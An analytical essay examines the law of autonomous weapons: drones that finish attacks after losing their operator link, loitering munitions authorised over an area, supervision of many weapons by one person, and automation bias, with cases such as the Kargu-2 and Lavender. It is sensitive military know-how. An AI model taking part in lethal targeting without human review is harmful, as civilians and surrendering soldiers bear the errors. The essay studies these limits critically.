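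The newer text has much the same effect because it limits semi-autonomous weapons to individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Such a group can be a particular formation of tanks, but not all tanks of a given model. A weapon designed to choose a new target after losing contact with its operator therefore counts as autonomous, so senior officials must normally approve it before development and again before fielding.

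The 2023 directive also covers engagements that go wrong. Testing and procedures must give sufficient confidence that a weapon will complete its engagement within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended. If the weapon cannot stay within those limits, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator. Without a link it cannot get that input, so it must stop. But losing the link does not by itself trigger this requirement, so a drone that is still following the approved truck within the intended limits may continue.

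In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days. No replacement appears to be public as of early December 2026, so the 2023 version is the latest available text.

### Forty seconds without a way to call it off

Suppose a pilot marks a target 1,000 metres from the drone and the link fails at that moment. At 25 metres a second (90 kilometres an hour), the drone takes 40 seconds to arrive, and nobody can call off the attack in that time. A person walking at a normal pace covers about 55 metres in 40 seconds, enough to leave a house and reach a vehicle parked outside. A car at 50 kilometres an hour covers more than 550 metres. If the pilot waits to mark the target until the drone is 500 metres away, the flight takes 20 seconds.

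Developers are also working on much longer gaps between a person's choice of target and the strike. The Kyiv Independent describes a test in western Ukraine in which a reconnaissance drone photographed a car from several angles and sent the images to a cheap attack drone, which then used its own camera to find the car. Light rain blurred the camera and sent the drone off course for some 20 minutes. The operators did not intervene, and the drone eventually corrected its course and reached the car. The newspaper estimates that this method could extend last-mile targeting to 100 kilometres or more. A flight of that length takes over an hour at 25 metres a second, and by then the car may have a different driver or be carrying children.

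Even 40 seconds is long enough for the grounds for an attack to disappear. The soldier the pilot marked may surrender. Another drone may get there first and leave the soldier unconscious. A civilian may stop to help, so that an attack that threatened no civilians when the pilot approved it would now kill one. A pilot with a working link might see any of this and would have to reconsider, but without the link the attack goes ahead on information that is 40 seconds old.

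The software can also follow the wrong object even when nothing relevant has changed on the ground. If two vehicles cross in front of the camera, the tracker may switch from one to the other. The drone would then hit a vehicle the pilot had not approved, which would be an unintended engagement. The software is unlikely to detect the error. Kate Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told the Kyiv Independent that Ukraine's visual data come mostly from cheap analogue cameras. Bondar said software trained on such data can tell a tank from a person, but the problem of telling a soldier from a civilian "has not been solved".

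### Can a soldier surrender to a drone that nobody is watching?

Article 41 of Additional Protocol I forbids an attacker to target people whom the attacker recognises, or should recognise in the circumstances, as out of the fight, or *hors de combat*. This covers anyone who is in the enemy's power, clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or is unable to fight back because of wounds or sickness. They lose the protection if they commit a hostile act or try to escape. Russia and Ukraine are parties to the Protocol. The Hague Regulations of 1907, which also bind the United States, forbid killing or wounding an enemy who has surrendered.

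Russian soldiers have surrendered to Ukrainian drones by gesturing at the camera, which works only if somebody is watching. A pilot who still has a video link and can steer must turn the drone away from a soldier who drops a rifle and raises both hands. If the link has failed, nobody sees the gesture, and software that tracks a human figure registers raised arms only as a change of shape.

This probably would not breach Article 41, because the soldier was a lawful target when the pilot marked them and the article depends on what the attacker recognises or should recognise. An artillery crew does not break the rule when a shell lands on someone who surrendered while it was in the air. But the words "should be recognised" leave room to judge the attacker's conduct. A pilot who chooses to stop watching a working video feed after locking on deserves less sympathy than one whose feed has been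 jammed. A sensible policy would require pilots to keep watching and be ready to take over for as long as the equipment allows.

The problem is also narrower for some targets than others. A tank remains a lawful target after its crew has climbed out, although the crew gain protection if they surrender. An incoming attack drone has nobody aboard to surrender or be wounded. RBC-Ukraine reports that Ukrainian operators increasingly lock interceptors onto Russian Shahed drones and let the interceptors complete the attack themselves. Commanders could keep the benefits of terminal guidance with less risk of violating Article 41 if they used the unsupervised final approach only against equipment, and used drones with a working link to their operators against individual soldiers.

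### Is this any different from a fire-and-forget missile?

For decades, armies have used missiles that steer themselves to a target after a gunner has picked it and fired. The US directive treats such missiles as semi-autonomous. This includes missiles that lock on only after launch, provided that the procedures for using them maximise the chance that the seeker will find only what the operator selected. On this view, terminal guidance adds a cheap camera and a better tracker to an arrangement that lawyers accepted long ago. Deveraux's argument that a human is always in the loop leads to the same conclusion.

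The drone compares well with missiles and artillery in some respects. Its pilot may have seen the target from closer than a missile gunner would, and certainly from closer than most artillery crews would. A jammed drone without terminal guidance may come down anywhere with its explosives on board, so software that brings it to the approved target instead may reduce the risk to everyone else.

This argument is convincing about who chooses the target but weaker about what happens afterwards. A missile averaging 150 metres a second covers the last kilometre in less than seven seconds, while the drone in the example needs 40. Anti-tank missiles are also expensive, which discourages armies from firing them at single soldiers. The Fourth Law's guidance module costs roughly $70, so an army can afford to send a drone fitted with it after one person, and attacks would then routinely raise the question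 of whether the target is surrendering or wounded. If something that would have made the pilot turn away happened in only one attack in 500, then 10,000 attacks would include 20 such cases. There appear to be no public figures for the real rate.

A fairer comparison may be with the same drone under its pilot's control, since an FPV pilot can abandon an attack until the link is lost. Where a fibre-optic drone can reach the target, the commander can use one to avoid jamming and keep the option of abandoning the attack. The duty to take precautions covers the choice of weapon, so the availability of a fibre-optic drone should matter a good deal when civilians are nearby. Such drones will not help far behind the front, where the flights are longest.

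An army can also change what the new weapons do more easily than it could change the old missiles. Software that can recognise a vehicle well enough to follow it through trees can already do part of the job of searching for another vehicle. Azhnyuk told the Kyiv Independent that full autonomy was already feasible in one-off demonstrations, but that mass deployment was still far off. On a suitably equipped drone, switching from a continue policy to a new-target policy might take only a software update and a new order, and the drone would look the same from the outside.

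## Can a commander approve an area and a type of target instead of a particular target?

Under the area authorisation model, a commander approves attacks on targets that nobody has found yet. The commander specifies in the order where and for how long the weapon may search, which class of target it may attack and how many attacks it may carry out. The weapon then selects individual targets within those limits, as Ukraine's Hornets appear to do.

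A brigade might know that the enemy has air-defence radars somewhere in a valley but be unable to locate them. Its commander could send a loitering munition to search an area 10 kilometres long and 5 wide between two and three in the morning, with permission to attack up to two radars. If it finds none by three o'clock, it must fly home or destroy itself. The place and the period determine which people and vehicles the weapon could encounter, and the cap on attacks limits the damage if the commander has misjudged something. A short period also makes it less likely that the order will be out of date when the weapon attacks. *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a US working paper for the Geneva talks, gives the example of a ceasefire agreed between authorisation and engagement. An attack on an authorised target could then be an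 unintended engagement.

The weapon cannot apply a phrase like "air-defence radars" directly, so it compares its sensor readings with a target profile. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (International Committee of the Red Cross, 2025) describes this profile as a generalised pattern, such as the shape, speed or radar signature of a type of military vehicle. A profile can match military radars closely because few civilian objects emit the same signals, but a profile of enemy supply trucks would also fit civilian trucks, since armies often use the same ones as builders and farmers.

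People therefore do part of the choosing when they write the order and the profile. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, describes target selection as a gradual narrowing of candidates, which people begin and the machine finishes. The more people narrow the candidates before launch, the more human judgement an area authorisation contains. An order to attack "any radar of this model in this valley before three o'clock" leaves the weapon much less to decide than one to attack "any military vehicle east of the river".

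### Weapons that search

The US Navy developed an early weapon of this kind in the 1980s, the Tomahawk anti-ship missile. As Deveraux describes it, a crew fired the missile towards an enemy ship beyond the horizon. Because the ship would have moved by the time the missile arrived, the missile switched on a radar and searched the water that the ship could have reached. In half an hour, a ship travelling at 30 knots can cover about 28 kilometres in any direction, so it could be anywhere within roughly 2,400 square kilometres of water that may also contain merchant ships.

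The Navy never fired the missile at an enemy. Paul Scharre, whom Deveraux quotes, calls it the first operational fully autonomous weapon. He thinks commanders were reluctant to fire such an expensive missile without knowing where the target was.

A US Army artillery shell of the same era searched a much smaller area. It released two submunitions on parachutes, each of which scanned a circle about 150 metres across for armoured vehicles and fired down at what it found. US forces used their limited stock in Iraq in 2003 and destroyed nearly 50 vehicles. Deveraux classes the shell as semi-autonomous because it attacks a group of targets that people have already chosen. The search is confined to that small circle and ends when the submunition lands, so gunners who have just seen an armoured column there can reasonably expect it to find tanks. A ship's crew firing a Tomahawk knew far less about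 what else the missile's radar might pick up.

The Low Cost Autonomous Attack Submunition, a joint US Air Force and Army project, fell between the two. The Air Force pursued a powered version that would search a broad area with a laser sensor and recognise several kinds of ground vehicle. It passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it. Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, attributes this to fear of unintended engagements, "especially as the search area expanded or the duration of the mission was extended". Pentagon leaders apparently doubted that target recognition good enough for a small area and a short flight would be safe enough for a larger area and a longer flight.

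Israel's Harpy avoids some of this difficulty because its target class is very narrow. This loitering munition waits for an enemy radar to transmit, then dives on the source. The United States noted in 2018 that many states have used weapons that detect enemy radar signals. A radar's signal is good evidence that the object is military, but it does not show what is near it. A radar beside a hospital transmits the same way as one on an empty hill, so someone has to consider the hospital before launch.

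### Weapons that wait

Other weapons stay in one place and attack what comes to them. The US Navy's Mark 60 CAPTOR, a Cold War sea mine, lay on the seabed, listened for submarines and launched a torpedo when it detected one. The Navy intended it to block the route that Soviet submarines would take between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. According to Deveraux, surface ships did not set it off, which ruled out attacks on nearly all civilian traffic. Commanders would still have had to keep friendly submarines away.

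A sentry gun covers a much smaller area, which its owners can study in advance, but its targets are often people. A target profile based on a moving human figure would match a soldier, a deserter or a shepherd. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could be used against people without a significant risk of breaking the law, partly because sensors cannot reliably recognise a surrender.

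Deveraux proposes a drone barrier, or "aerial minefield", made of loitering munitions that would patrol a set zone and attack only certain targets. An operator could switch it off to let friendly or neutral traffic pass, then move the drones elsewhere. One version would attack only armoured or tracked vehicles, so ordinary cars and trucks should be relatively safe.

A second version would watch an enemy supply route and attack any group of three or more vehicles, or any bulk fuel carrier. This is much riskier, because an aid convoy also has three or more vehicles and civilian petrol stations get their fuel from tankers. Elsewhere in the monograph, Deveraux suggests that policy could forbid autonomous attacks on wheeled military vehicles that resemble civilian ones, which would seem to rule out most of this mission. The legal difficulty is that a tank is a military objective by its nature,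 whereas a truck becomes one only through its use. The ICRC points out that a civilian vehicle requisitioned by an army to carry troops is a lawful target only while it serves that purpose, but counting vehicles does not show what they are carrying.

### What happened in Libya in 2020?

The best-known claim that such a weapon has hunted people comes from Libya's civil war. In spring 2020, forces of the Tripoli government, with Turkish support, drove back Khalifa Haftar's army. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitored the arms embargo, wrote that supply convoys and retreating soldiers had been "hunted down and remotely engaged". It attributed these attacks to armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2". The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that dives onto its target. The panel said the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets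 without requiring data connectivity" with an operator, and called this a "fire, forget and find" capability.

If a Kargu-2 did this to Haftar's soldiers, it was operating under area authorisation, because someone launched it before it had found a target. But the panel's wording allows other explanations. The word "or" means that piloted drones might have carried out any particular attack. "Programmed to" describes a capability, not its use in a given strike. The Kargu-2 can also be flown manually, as KPBS (2021) reported, and after the panel's report its maker denied that it could strike autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. The passage gives no date, place or number of victims for any Kargu-2 strike. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) therefore treats the passage as a report of possible use,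 and notes that the panel does not say for certain that such weapons killed anyone.

Some news coverage went further than the panel. An article from The Verge, reprinted in the ICRC's online casebook, notes that the panel did not directly report any deaths from autonomous weapons. But the article says that Haftar's forces "suffered significant casualties" as a result of the drone attacks. In the panel's text, that phrase is in a sentence about Haftar's Pantsir S-1 air-defence systems, which the drones were helping to defeat.

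The panel's report is reasonable evidence that Kargu-2s reached Libya and that the panel believed they could attack without a link. It does not establish that one of them chose a human target. It also doesn't include what area, period and target class the operators set, if they set any, and those facts would matter most in judging an area authorisation. The same report lists a Harpy among the weapons delivered to the Tripoli side, and there is much less dispute that a Harpy finds its own targets.

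### Ten tanks and 400 civilian vehicles

A weapon searching for targets among civilian traffic has the same problem with false alarms as Patriot. Suppose a commander approves attacks on tanks in an area that contains 10 enemy tanks and 400 civilian vehicles. The weapon recognises 90% of the tanks and mistakes 1% of the civilian vehicles for tanks. On average, it will attack 9 tanks and 4 civilian vehicles. Almost a third of its attacks would be on civilian vehicles, even though it classifies nearly 99% of all vehicles correctly.

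The weapon now stays for three hours, and a road brings 400 new civilian vehicles into the box each hour, including the original 400 in the first. No more tanks arrive. The weapon examines 1,200 civilian vehicles and attacks 12 of them. It still attacks only 9 tanks, because all the tanks it can recognise are gone after the first hour. The second and third hours therefore add eight attacks on civilian vehicles and no military gain.

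The table compares these cases with two variations. In the first, engineers halve the rate at which the weapon mistakes civilian vehicles for tanks. In the second, the commander redraws the box to exclude the road, so it still contains all 10 tanks but only 20 civilian vehicles.

| Case | Civilian vehicles examined | Tanks attacked | Civilian vehicles attacked | Share of attacks that hit civilian vehicles |
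|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original box, one hour | 400 | 9 | 4 | 31% |
| Original box, three hours | 1,200 | 9 | 12 | 57% |
| Three hours, error rate halved to 0.5% | 1,200 | 9 | 6 | 40% |
| Box without the road, one hour | 20 | 9 | 0.2 | 2% |

The better software does not make up for the longer mission. Redrawing the approved area helps far more than halving the error rate, and requires no new technology. In general, the expected number of civilian vehicles attacked is the error rate multiplied by the number of civilian vehicles the weapon examines. The area and duration of the mission determine how many it examines.

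A limit on the number of attacks helps in a different way, by reducing the number of mistakes but not their proportion. If the commander allows only five attacks in the first hour, and the weapon comes across its targets in random order, it will hit three or four tanks and one or two civilian vehicles on average.

These figures are illustrative and do not describe a real weapon. They assume that the weapon examines every vehicle once, has enough munitions to attack everything it identifies as a tank, and always hits, that nobody intervenes, and that drivers do not turn back when they see explosions. If the weapon examines each vehicle several times, it has more chances to make a mistake. Errors may also cluster. If the software confuses tanks with a particular kind of farm machine, a district with 50 of those machines could lose nearly all of them, even if the average error rate in tests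 was 1%.

The US government's *U.S. Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) lists factors a commander should consider when estimating civilian harm, including the civilians present in the area while the weapon operates, how well the weapon selects targets, and how many military objectives there are for it to find. A commander therefore needs information about the area as well as the weapon's test results.

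### May an army treat the whole area as the target?

One legal argument for area authorisation largely avoids the problem of accuracy. In its 2018 paper, the United States compared an autonomous weapon confined to an area that is itself a military objective, such as an enemy headquarters complex, with artillery, which armies use against such areas. Gunners who shell a headquarters do not have to choose each truck and hut inside it. If they may lawfully hit any part of the complex, it is hard to see why a weapon that attacks only the trucks, and would probably do less damage, should be unlawful.

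This argument is sound for the case it describes. Land can be a military objective because of its location, and the ICRC gives a hill as an example. But that does not make everyone inside the area a target. Medics, the wounded and soldiers who surrender keep their protection, and the commander must still weigh any expected harm to civilians.

The argument covers few of the places where a commander would most want a weapon that searches. If everything in an area is a lawful target, the weapon's ability to tell one object from another is of limited use. That ability is most useful in a place like a valley with 10 tanks among hundreds of other vehicles, but the valley as a whole is not a military objective. Approving a larger area does not solve the problem. Additional Protocol I, as quoted by Corn (2016) in *Autonomous weapons systems*, prohibits bombardment that treats clearly separate military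 objectives in a town, or another concentration of civilians, as a single objective. Three clearly separate command posts in a town are therefore three targets, and the streets between them are not part of any target.

In 2020 the United States said that a commander can also comply with the rule of distinction, whatever the status of the area, by aiming at potential targets that are military objectives, if the weapon recognises them with "sufficient reliability". Attacks in the valley, in the sea that a Tomahawk searched and on the radars that a Harpy targets would all have to meet this condition. The US paper gives no figure for sufficient reliability, and a single figure would make little sense, since the same weapon may be safe in a desert and dangerous beside a motorway.

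On the ICRC's stricter view, an attack is indiscriminate if the user activates a weapon against enemy vehicles when civilian vehicles in the area "could reasonably be expected to trigger" strikes. In the example of the 10 tanks, the commander expects about four such strikes, and the chance of none is less than 2%. The launch would therefore be unlawful on this view, however valuable the tanks. The American approach leaves more room to argue that the weapon is reliable enough and that the expected civilian harm is not excessive.

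The ICRC's argument is stronger when the mistakes are this predictable. The commander in the example knows roughly how many civilian vehicles the weapon will attack, although not which ones, whereas nobody foresees a pilot's misidentification of a single car. It also seems wrong to call this harm incidental, because the weapon aims at those vehicles.

But a strict version of the ICRC's rule would be very hard to satisfy, since no weapon has an error rate of zero. Soldiers make mistakes at a predictable rate too, and an army that fights in a city for a month can expect to kill some civilians through misidentification. The duty to take precautions is more workable. If the commander can leave the road out of the box without leaving out any of the tanks, keeping the road in is very hard to justify. If the tanks are on the road among the traffic, the commander may have to use a weapon that lets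 a person examine each target.

### One attack or thirteen?

In the first hour of the example, the weapon strikes 13 vehicles after a single launch. The definition of an attack in Additional Protocol I does not settle whether this is one attack or 13, or when an attack by such a weapon begins.

If the launch counts as a single attack, the commander can weigh the expected harm to four civilian vehicles against the advantage of destroying nine tanks. If each strike counts as a separate attack, each must be lawful by itself, and destroying a family's car brings no military advantage that could justify it.

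The ICRC treats each engagement as a separate attack, but says they all begin when a person activates the weapon. Users must therefore assess every strike the weapon might carry out, over the whole area and period, before they activate it. The ICRC does allow them to consider some strikes together. If several loitering munitions attack radars in one air-defence network, for example, the commander may count what each strike contributes to defeating the network. Ten states, including Britain, France and Germany, have emphasised that commanders should judge the military advantage from an attack as a whole. Even then, an attack needs definite limits. The advocacy group Article 36 (2015) warned that autonomy could stretch the word "attack" until one approval covers many uses of force that no person has considered separately.

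The United States takes a looser view in *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019), suggesting that merely activating a weapon "might not constitute an 'attack' at all", and that one firing may be only part of an attack. The point about activation makes sense for a defensive gun that a crew switches on when no missile is coming, since the gun may never fire, but less sense for a weapon sent into a valley to find tanks, where violence is the expected result of the launch. The disagreement is narrower in practice, because the same paper has commanders assess the risk to civilians when they activate the weapon, whether or not activation counts as an attack.

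Sari objects to the ICRC's timing for another reason. Sari argues that the duty to verify a target concerns the actual person or object the weapon will strike, so nobody can complete the verification before that person or object is known. Sari divides the task into gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding the target's legal character, and establishing which particular object is the target. A commander who orders attacks on enemy tanks can settle much of this beforehand, because tanks are military objectives and tests give some idea of how reliably the weapon recognises them. But whether the object in front of the camera is a tank remains unknown until the weapon gets there.

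The judgement about civilian harm has the same gap, because the commander does not know at launch who will be standing near each tank. Sari points out that the rule of proportionality applies only to attacks on military objectives, so verification has to come first. Sari's account describes the weapon's operation more accurately, but the ICRC is right that a person without a link to the weapon cannot make a judgement after launch. Together, the two views favour orders that leave little undecided at launch by limiting the attack to a small area, a short period and targets whose status is unlikely to change. Proposals in the international talks would turn similar limits into rules.

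### How far does the comparison with mines go?

Armies have long used mines, which attack whatever sets them off, and states have negotiated detailed rules for them. The United States relied on this precedent in 2019. It can be lawful for a commander who expects an armoured attack to lay anti-tank mines in a mountain pass without knowing which tanks will set them off. The ICRC also cites mine law to support its view on timing, because several of the rules that usually govern attacks apply to mines from the moment soldiers lay them.

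The main rules for land mines, in Amended Protocol II of 1996 to the CCW, limit where mines may be used and how long they may stay active. Hand-laid anti-personnel mines must be in a marked, fenced and monitored area unless they destroy and deactivate themselves. When aircraft or artillery scatter such mines, no more than 10% may fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and a backup mechanism must ensure that no more than one in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days. The parties must also record where they lay mines and give civilians effective warning unless circumstances do not permit it. Many states have gone further by joining the 1997 convention that bans anti-personnel mines.

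The US paper recommends considering warnings, monitoring and self-deactivation for autonomous weapons that armies use much as they use mines. Experience with mines also supports the emphasis on where a weapon is used. Corn compares the anti-personnel mine, which is widely condemned, with the Phalanx gun, which is not. Neither can meaningfully distinguish a lawful target from a civilian. Phalanx is acceptable because hardly anything except a real missile approaches a warship low and fast at sea, whereas anyone may walk across a mined field.

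Of the rules for minefields, marking is the hardest to apply to weapons that fly. Fences and signs help a farmer avoid an ordinary minefield because it stays where soldiers laid it. A fence can't keep a flying weapon out of a valley, and a warning to everyone there would also reach the tank crews. Deveraux suggests that an army could mark an aerial minefield as it would an ordinary one, but also proposes a makeshift version that would exist only for a short, decisive period. Civilians might not learn of that version until it attacked.

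Mines harm people who come to them, while a weapon that searches for targets can attack a vehicle that has not moved all day. The vehicle's owner therefore cannot stay safe by keeping away from dangerous ground.

Old mines can kill for decades after a war, but a drone's battery or fuel usually runs out within hours. Deveraux adds that an operator can shut down a drone barrier without fear of leaving unexploded munitions behind, although this requires a working link, and a drone that crashes may still contain a live warhead. The time limits in mine law, such as 30 days, are meaningful for an object that lies still but would be far too long for a weapon that searches. In the example of the 10 tanks, two extra hours tripled the number of civilian vehicles attacked.

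Soldiers know that a loaded bus might set off an anti-tank mine that responds to weight, and they can plan for that. A weapon that uses image-recognition software is more selective, but it may fail in ways its users did not foresee. The ICRC compares using a weapon to firing blind if the user cannot sufficiently understand or predict its effects.

Mines are also a low standard for comparison. Armies have generally used other autonomous weapons only against military objects in places with few civilians, and almost always under human supervision. The ICRC notes that they used mines far less carefully, with unacceptable consequences for civilians. The United States argues from this that a weapon able to recognise enemy forces could be an improvement on a minefield, and that the duty to take precautions might even require commanders to prefer it. That is plausible if the weapon guards the same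 mountain pass for the same few hours, but much less so if the army sends it to search an inhabited valley that it would never have mined.

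## How many weapons or targets can one person supervise?

The one-to-many model saves staff by putting one person, or a small crew, in charge of many machines. In one form, the crew oversees a swarm of drones that coordinate among themselves, and sets goals for the group instead of flying each aircraft. In the other, software searches intelligence for possible targets, and an officer approves or rejects them. This second form need not involve an autonomous weapon, since ordinary aircraft and missiles may carry out the strikes. In both forms, decisions come up faster than a person can make them.

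### 150 proposals an hour

Suppose one person supervises ten weapons, and each weapon proposes a target every four minutes. Together the weapons make 150 proposals an hour. If the supervisor needs 30 seconds to review each proposal, they can check only 120 an hour, even working without a pause.

Under the approval model, the other 30 wait. If the pace continues for four hours, the queue grows to 120 proposals, and a new one waits an hour for review. By then the target may have left, or a family may have arrived next door. Under the veto model, the 30 go ahead unchecked, and nobody chooses which ones. They will probably cluster in the busiest minutes, when several weapons find possible targets at once and a human check would be most useful.

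A reviewer can also miss errors. Suppose the software is wrong about one proposal in ten, and the reviewer catches half of the errors in the proposals they check. Of the 120 proposals checked each hour, 12 are wrong and the reviewer misses 6. Under the veto model, the 30 unchecked proposals also go ahead, and 3 of them are wrong. That makes 9 wrong attacks an hour, most of them from proposals the reviewer checked. With a second reviewer, every proposal could be checked, but 7 or 8 wrong attacks an hour would remain because the reviewers would still miss half of the 15 errors.

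Robotics researchers call the number of machines one person can control "fan-out". The basic idea, given in *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026), is to divide the time a robot can safely go without attention by the time it takes to attend to it. For example, if a weapon can safely be left for four minutes and takes 30 seconds to attend to, the fan-out is eight. An early experiment by Olson and Wood, summarised in *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014), also found that the benefit of adding simulated robots levelled off at about eight. The match is a coincidence, and Olson and Wood thought the number depended heavily on the task.

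Commanders may be tempted to save staff by shortening reviews. If reviewers spend 10 seconds on each proposal instead of 30, the calculated fan-out rises from 8 weapons per person to 24, but the ratio doesn't account for whether anyone can notice a mistake in 10 seconds.

### One operator and a hundred robots

US civil rules require a waiver for one person to fly more than one small drone at a time, as *GURU* (2026) notes in a review of work on multi-aircraft teams. Military research has gone much further. In its CODE programme, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had one mission commander supervise several cooperating aircraft, including in trials without communications or GPS. Its OFFSET programme planned for teams of up to 250 air and ground robots. In field studies that Adams and colleagues published in 2023, one person could supervise 100 robots of mixed types, but the supervisor's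 measured workload repeatedly crossed the threshold for overload. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes the work of another OFFSET team, which set out to test whether one operator could command more than 150 vehicles.

These trials mainly concern the movement and tactics of a group. An operator can send 40 drones to surround a building with one instruction, and the drones divide the positions among themselves. Judging targets does not scale in the same way. If the 40 drones find 12 vehicles, someone has to consider each one, unless the operator approves the whole class in advance, which would be area authorisation. A demonstration that one person can direct 100 robots is therefore weak evidence that the same person could approve attacks for 100 armed ones.

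The number of drones one person supervises may also change during a mission, as some crash or the operator takes over a colleague's group. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) tested how people cope with such changes. They showed 34 people recruited online seven-second clips of simulated drones flying as a flock. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and the viewer had to report which of four colours it had been. In the first study, 16 people watched flocks of 4 to 20 drones that grew or shrank by at most two between clips, and these changes had little effect on accuracy. In the second, 18 people watched flocks of 8 to 24 drones with larger changes. They did worse when a flock grew by eight between clips than when its size stayed the same, and better when it shrank by eight.

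People also reported that their workload stayed high after the flock shrank slightly, as if they were still recovering from the larger one. The sample was small, and the task was artificial, since software could easily flag a missing drone. But the result is a reason not to staff for the average workload. An operator who copes well with 12 drones may do badly in the first moments after taking on another 12, and may have only a few seconds to use a veto. Hunt and colleagues also note that fan-out varies so much with the task, the controls and the swarm's behaviour that a universal limit would be impractical.

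### Do reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

Researchers have studied automation bias extensively, but few of their experiments used soldiers. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Each person identified ten aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. After answering, they usually received advice from an AI system or a human analyst, some of it deliberately wrong, and could change their answer.

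In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's recommendation in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. These rates understate the risk because they include trials in which the advice was correct. When Kahn and colleagues considered only wrong advice and adjusted for people's backgrounds, they estimated that cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%. Cadets also paid more attention than the public to how well tested the adviser was, changing their answers nearly twice as often when it had undergone extensive testing as when it was still in training.

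The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, but this figure probably overstates their distrust. The cadets' total of 516 trials is close to what we would expect if it included every easy round with AI advice (236 cadets, five rounds, and AI advice in four of nine conditions make about 524). If so, it includes cadets who first answered correctly, received AI advice that matched their answer, and had no reason to switch.

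The results are encouraging about training, although the cadets also differed from the public in other ways and took the test three years later. They are less reassuring about a targeting queue. The cadets made only ten decisions, so they had no time to become tired or complacent. They also chose an answer before they saw the advice, whereas an officer who reviews software proposals sees the machine's answer first. Armies could copy the experiment by having reviewers classify the object before they see the software's label, though this would take some extra time.

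Other evidence suggests that motivation makes a large difference. A 2025 review, *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in the task, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Where experts did work that resembled their own jobs, the evidence for bias was much weaker or absent. It should therefore help that a targeting officer is an expert with a great deal at stake. But an officer who has seen 200 good proposals in a row has little reason to expect a bad one, and an earlier review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people made more such errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

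People can also make a fatal mistake by ignoring the machine. Kahn and colleagues write that when the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air 655 in 1988, its Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as an airliner, and the crew overrode it. Training should therefore teach people when to trust the software, which is harder than teaching them to be suspicious of it in general.

### How much of the decision belongs to the person?

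Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a way to measure how much a person contributes to an outcome that they share with a machine. The measure comes from information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty. Let *Y* be the machine's classification of an object (target or not) and *X* the person's decision (attack or not). The person's share is

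*H*(*X* | *Y*) / *H*(*X*)

*H*(*X*) is the entropy of the person's decision, or how uncertain an observer is about it beforehand. *H*(*X* | *Y*) is the uncertainty that remains once the observer knows the machine's label. The person's share is zero if the label always predicts the decision, because no uncertainty remains, and 100% if the label doesn't help predict it at all.

For example, suppose the software labels half of all objects as targets, and the person agrees with either label 95% of the time. The entropy of the decision is 1 bit, and 0.29 bits remain after the label is known, so the person's share is 29%. If the person agrees 99% of the time, that share falls to 8%.

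Douer and Meyer apply the model to a weapon that classifies objects and a person who makes the final decision. The person and the machine each observe a different property of the object, such as its appearance and its radio emissions. The "sensitivity" of each is how well it can tell targets from everything else. When the machine's sensitivity is more than twice the person's, a rational person defers so often that their share drops below 20%. At three times, the person's share is close to zero. When the two are equally sensitive, the person's share is between 40% and 60% if both are good, and between 60% and 80% if both are poor, because a poor machine's advice is worth less.

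The person's share can rise if they value outcomes differently from the machine's designers, for example if they consider hitting a civilian much worse. They then have reason to disagree even with very capable software. The model also gives the same score whether the person must press a button to fire the weapon or to stop it from firing, because the same information reaches the same decision-maker. That would make the difference between "in the loop" and "on the loop" much smaller than many policies imply. But the model does not account for time. In the example of the ten weapons, 30 attacks an hour go ahead unchecked if the person must press a button to stop them, and none do if the person must press one to fire.

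The model optimistically assumes that the person is perfectly rational, knows exactly how reliable the machine is, and has separate information about the target. A reviewer who sees only what the software displays will usually contribute less. The measure also counts any influence the person has, whether or not their judgement is good, so someone who ignored the screen and tossed a coin would have a 100% share. A low share can be good for civilians if the software is better than the person at recognising them. But a person with a low share changes hardly any outcomes, so they cannot be called an important safeguard.

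### Lavender and the 20-second check

The best-known allegation of this kind concerns Israel's campaign in Gaza after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. In April 2024, +972 and Local Call published an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham into software called Lavender. Human Rights Watch (2024) describes Lavender as a machine-learning tool that scores Gaza residents on how likely they are to belong to an armed group. Officers reportedly set the score above which someone can be marked as a target. The software learns from people the military already suspects and looks for others who resemble them. A book by the head of Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence unit, suggests that sharing a chat group with a suspect or repeatedly changing phones could raise a person's score, but Human Rights Watch could not confirm this because it had no access to Lavender.

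Abraham's sources were unnamed intelligence officers. In a passage that Longreads (2024) reproduces, one recalled being little more than a "rubber stamp" early in the war, and spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure that the person was male. According to Fortune (2024), which could not verify the account, the sources put Lavender's accuracy at 90% and the number of people it listed at up to 37,000. If the 10% error rate applied to the whole list, up to about 3,700 people would have been listed wrongly, and checking that a target was male would not catch the errors involving men and boys.

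The Israeli military (IDF) rejects this account. It told the Guardian that it uses no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. It described the "system" as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people it may attack. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and its procedures require a separate assessment of the expected civilian harm.

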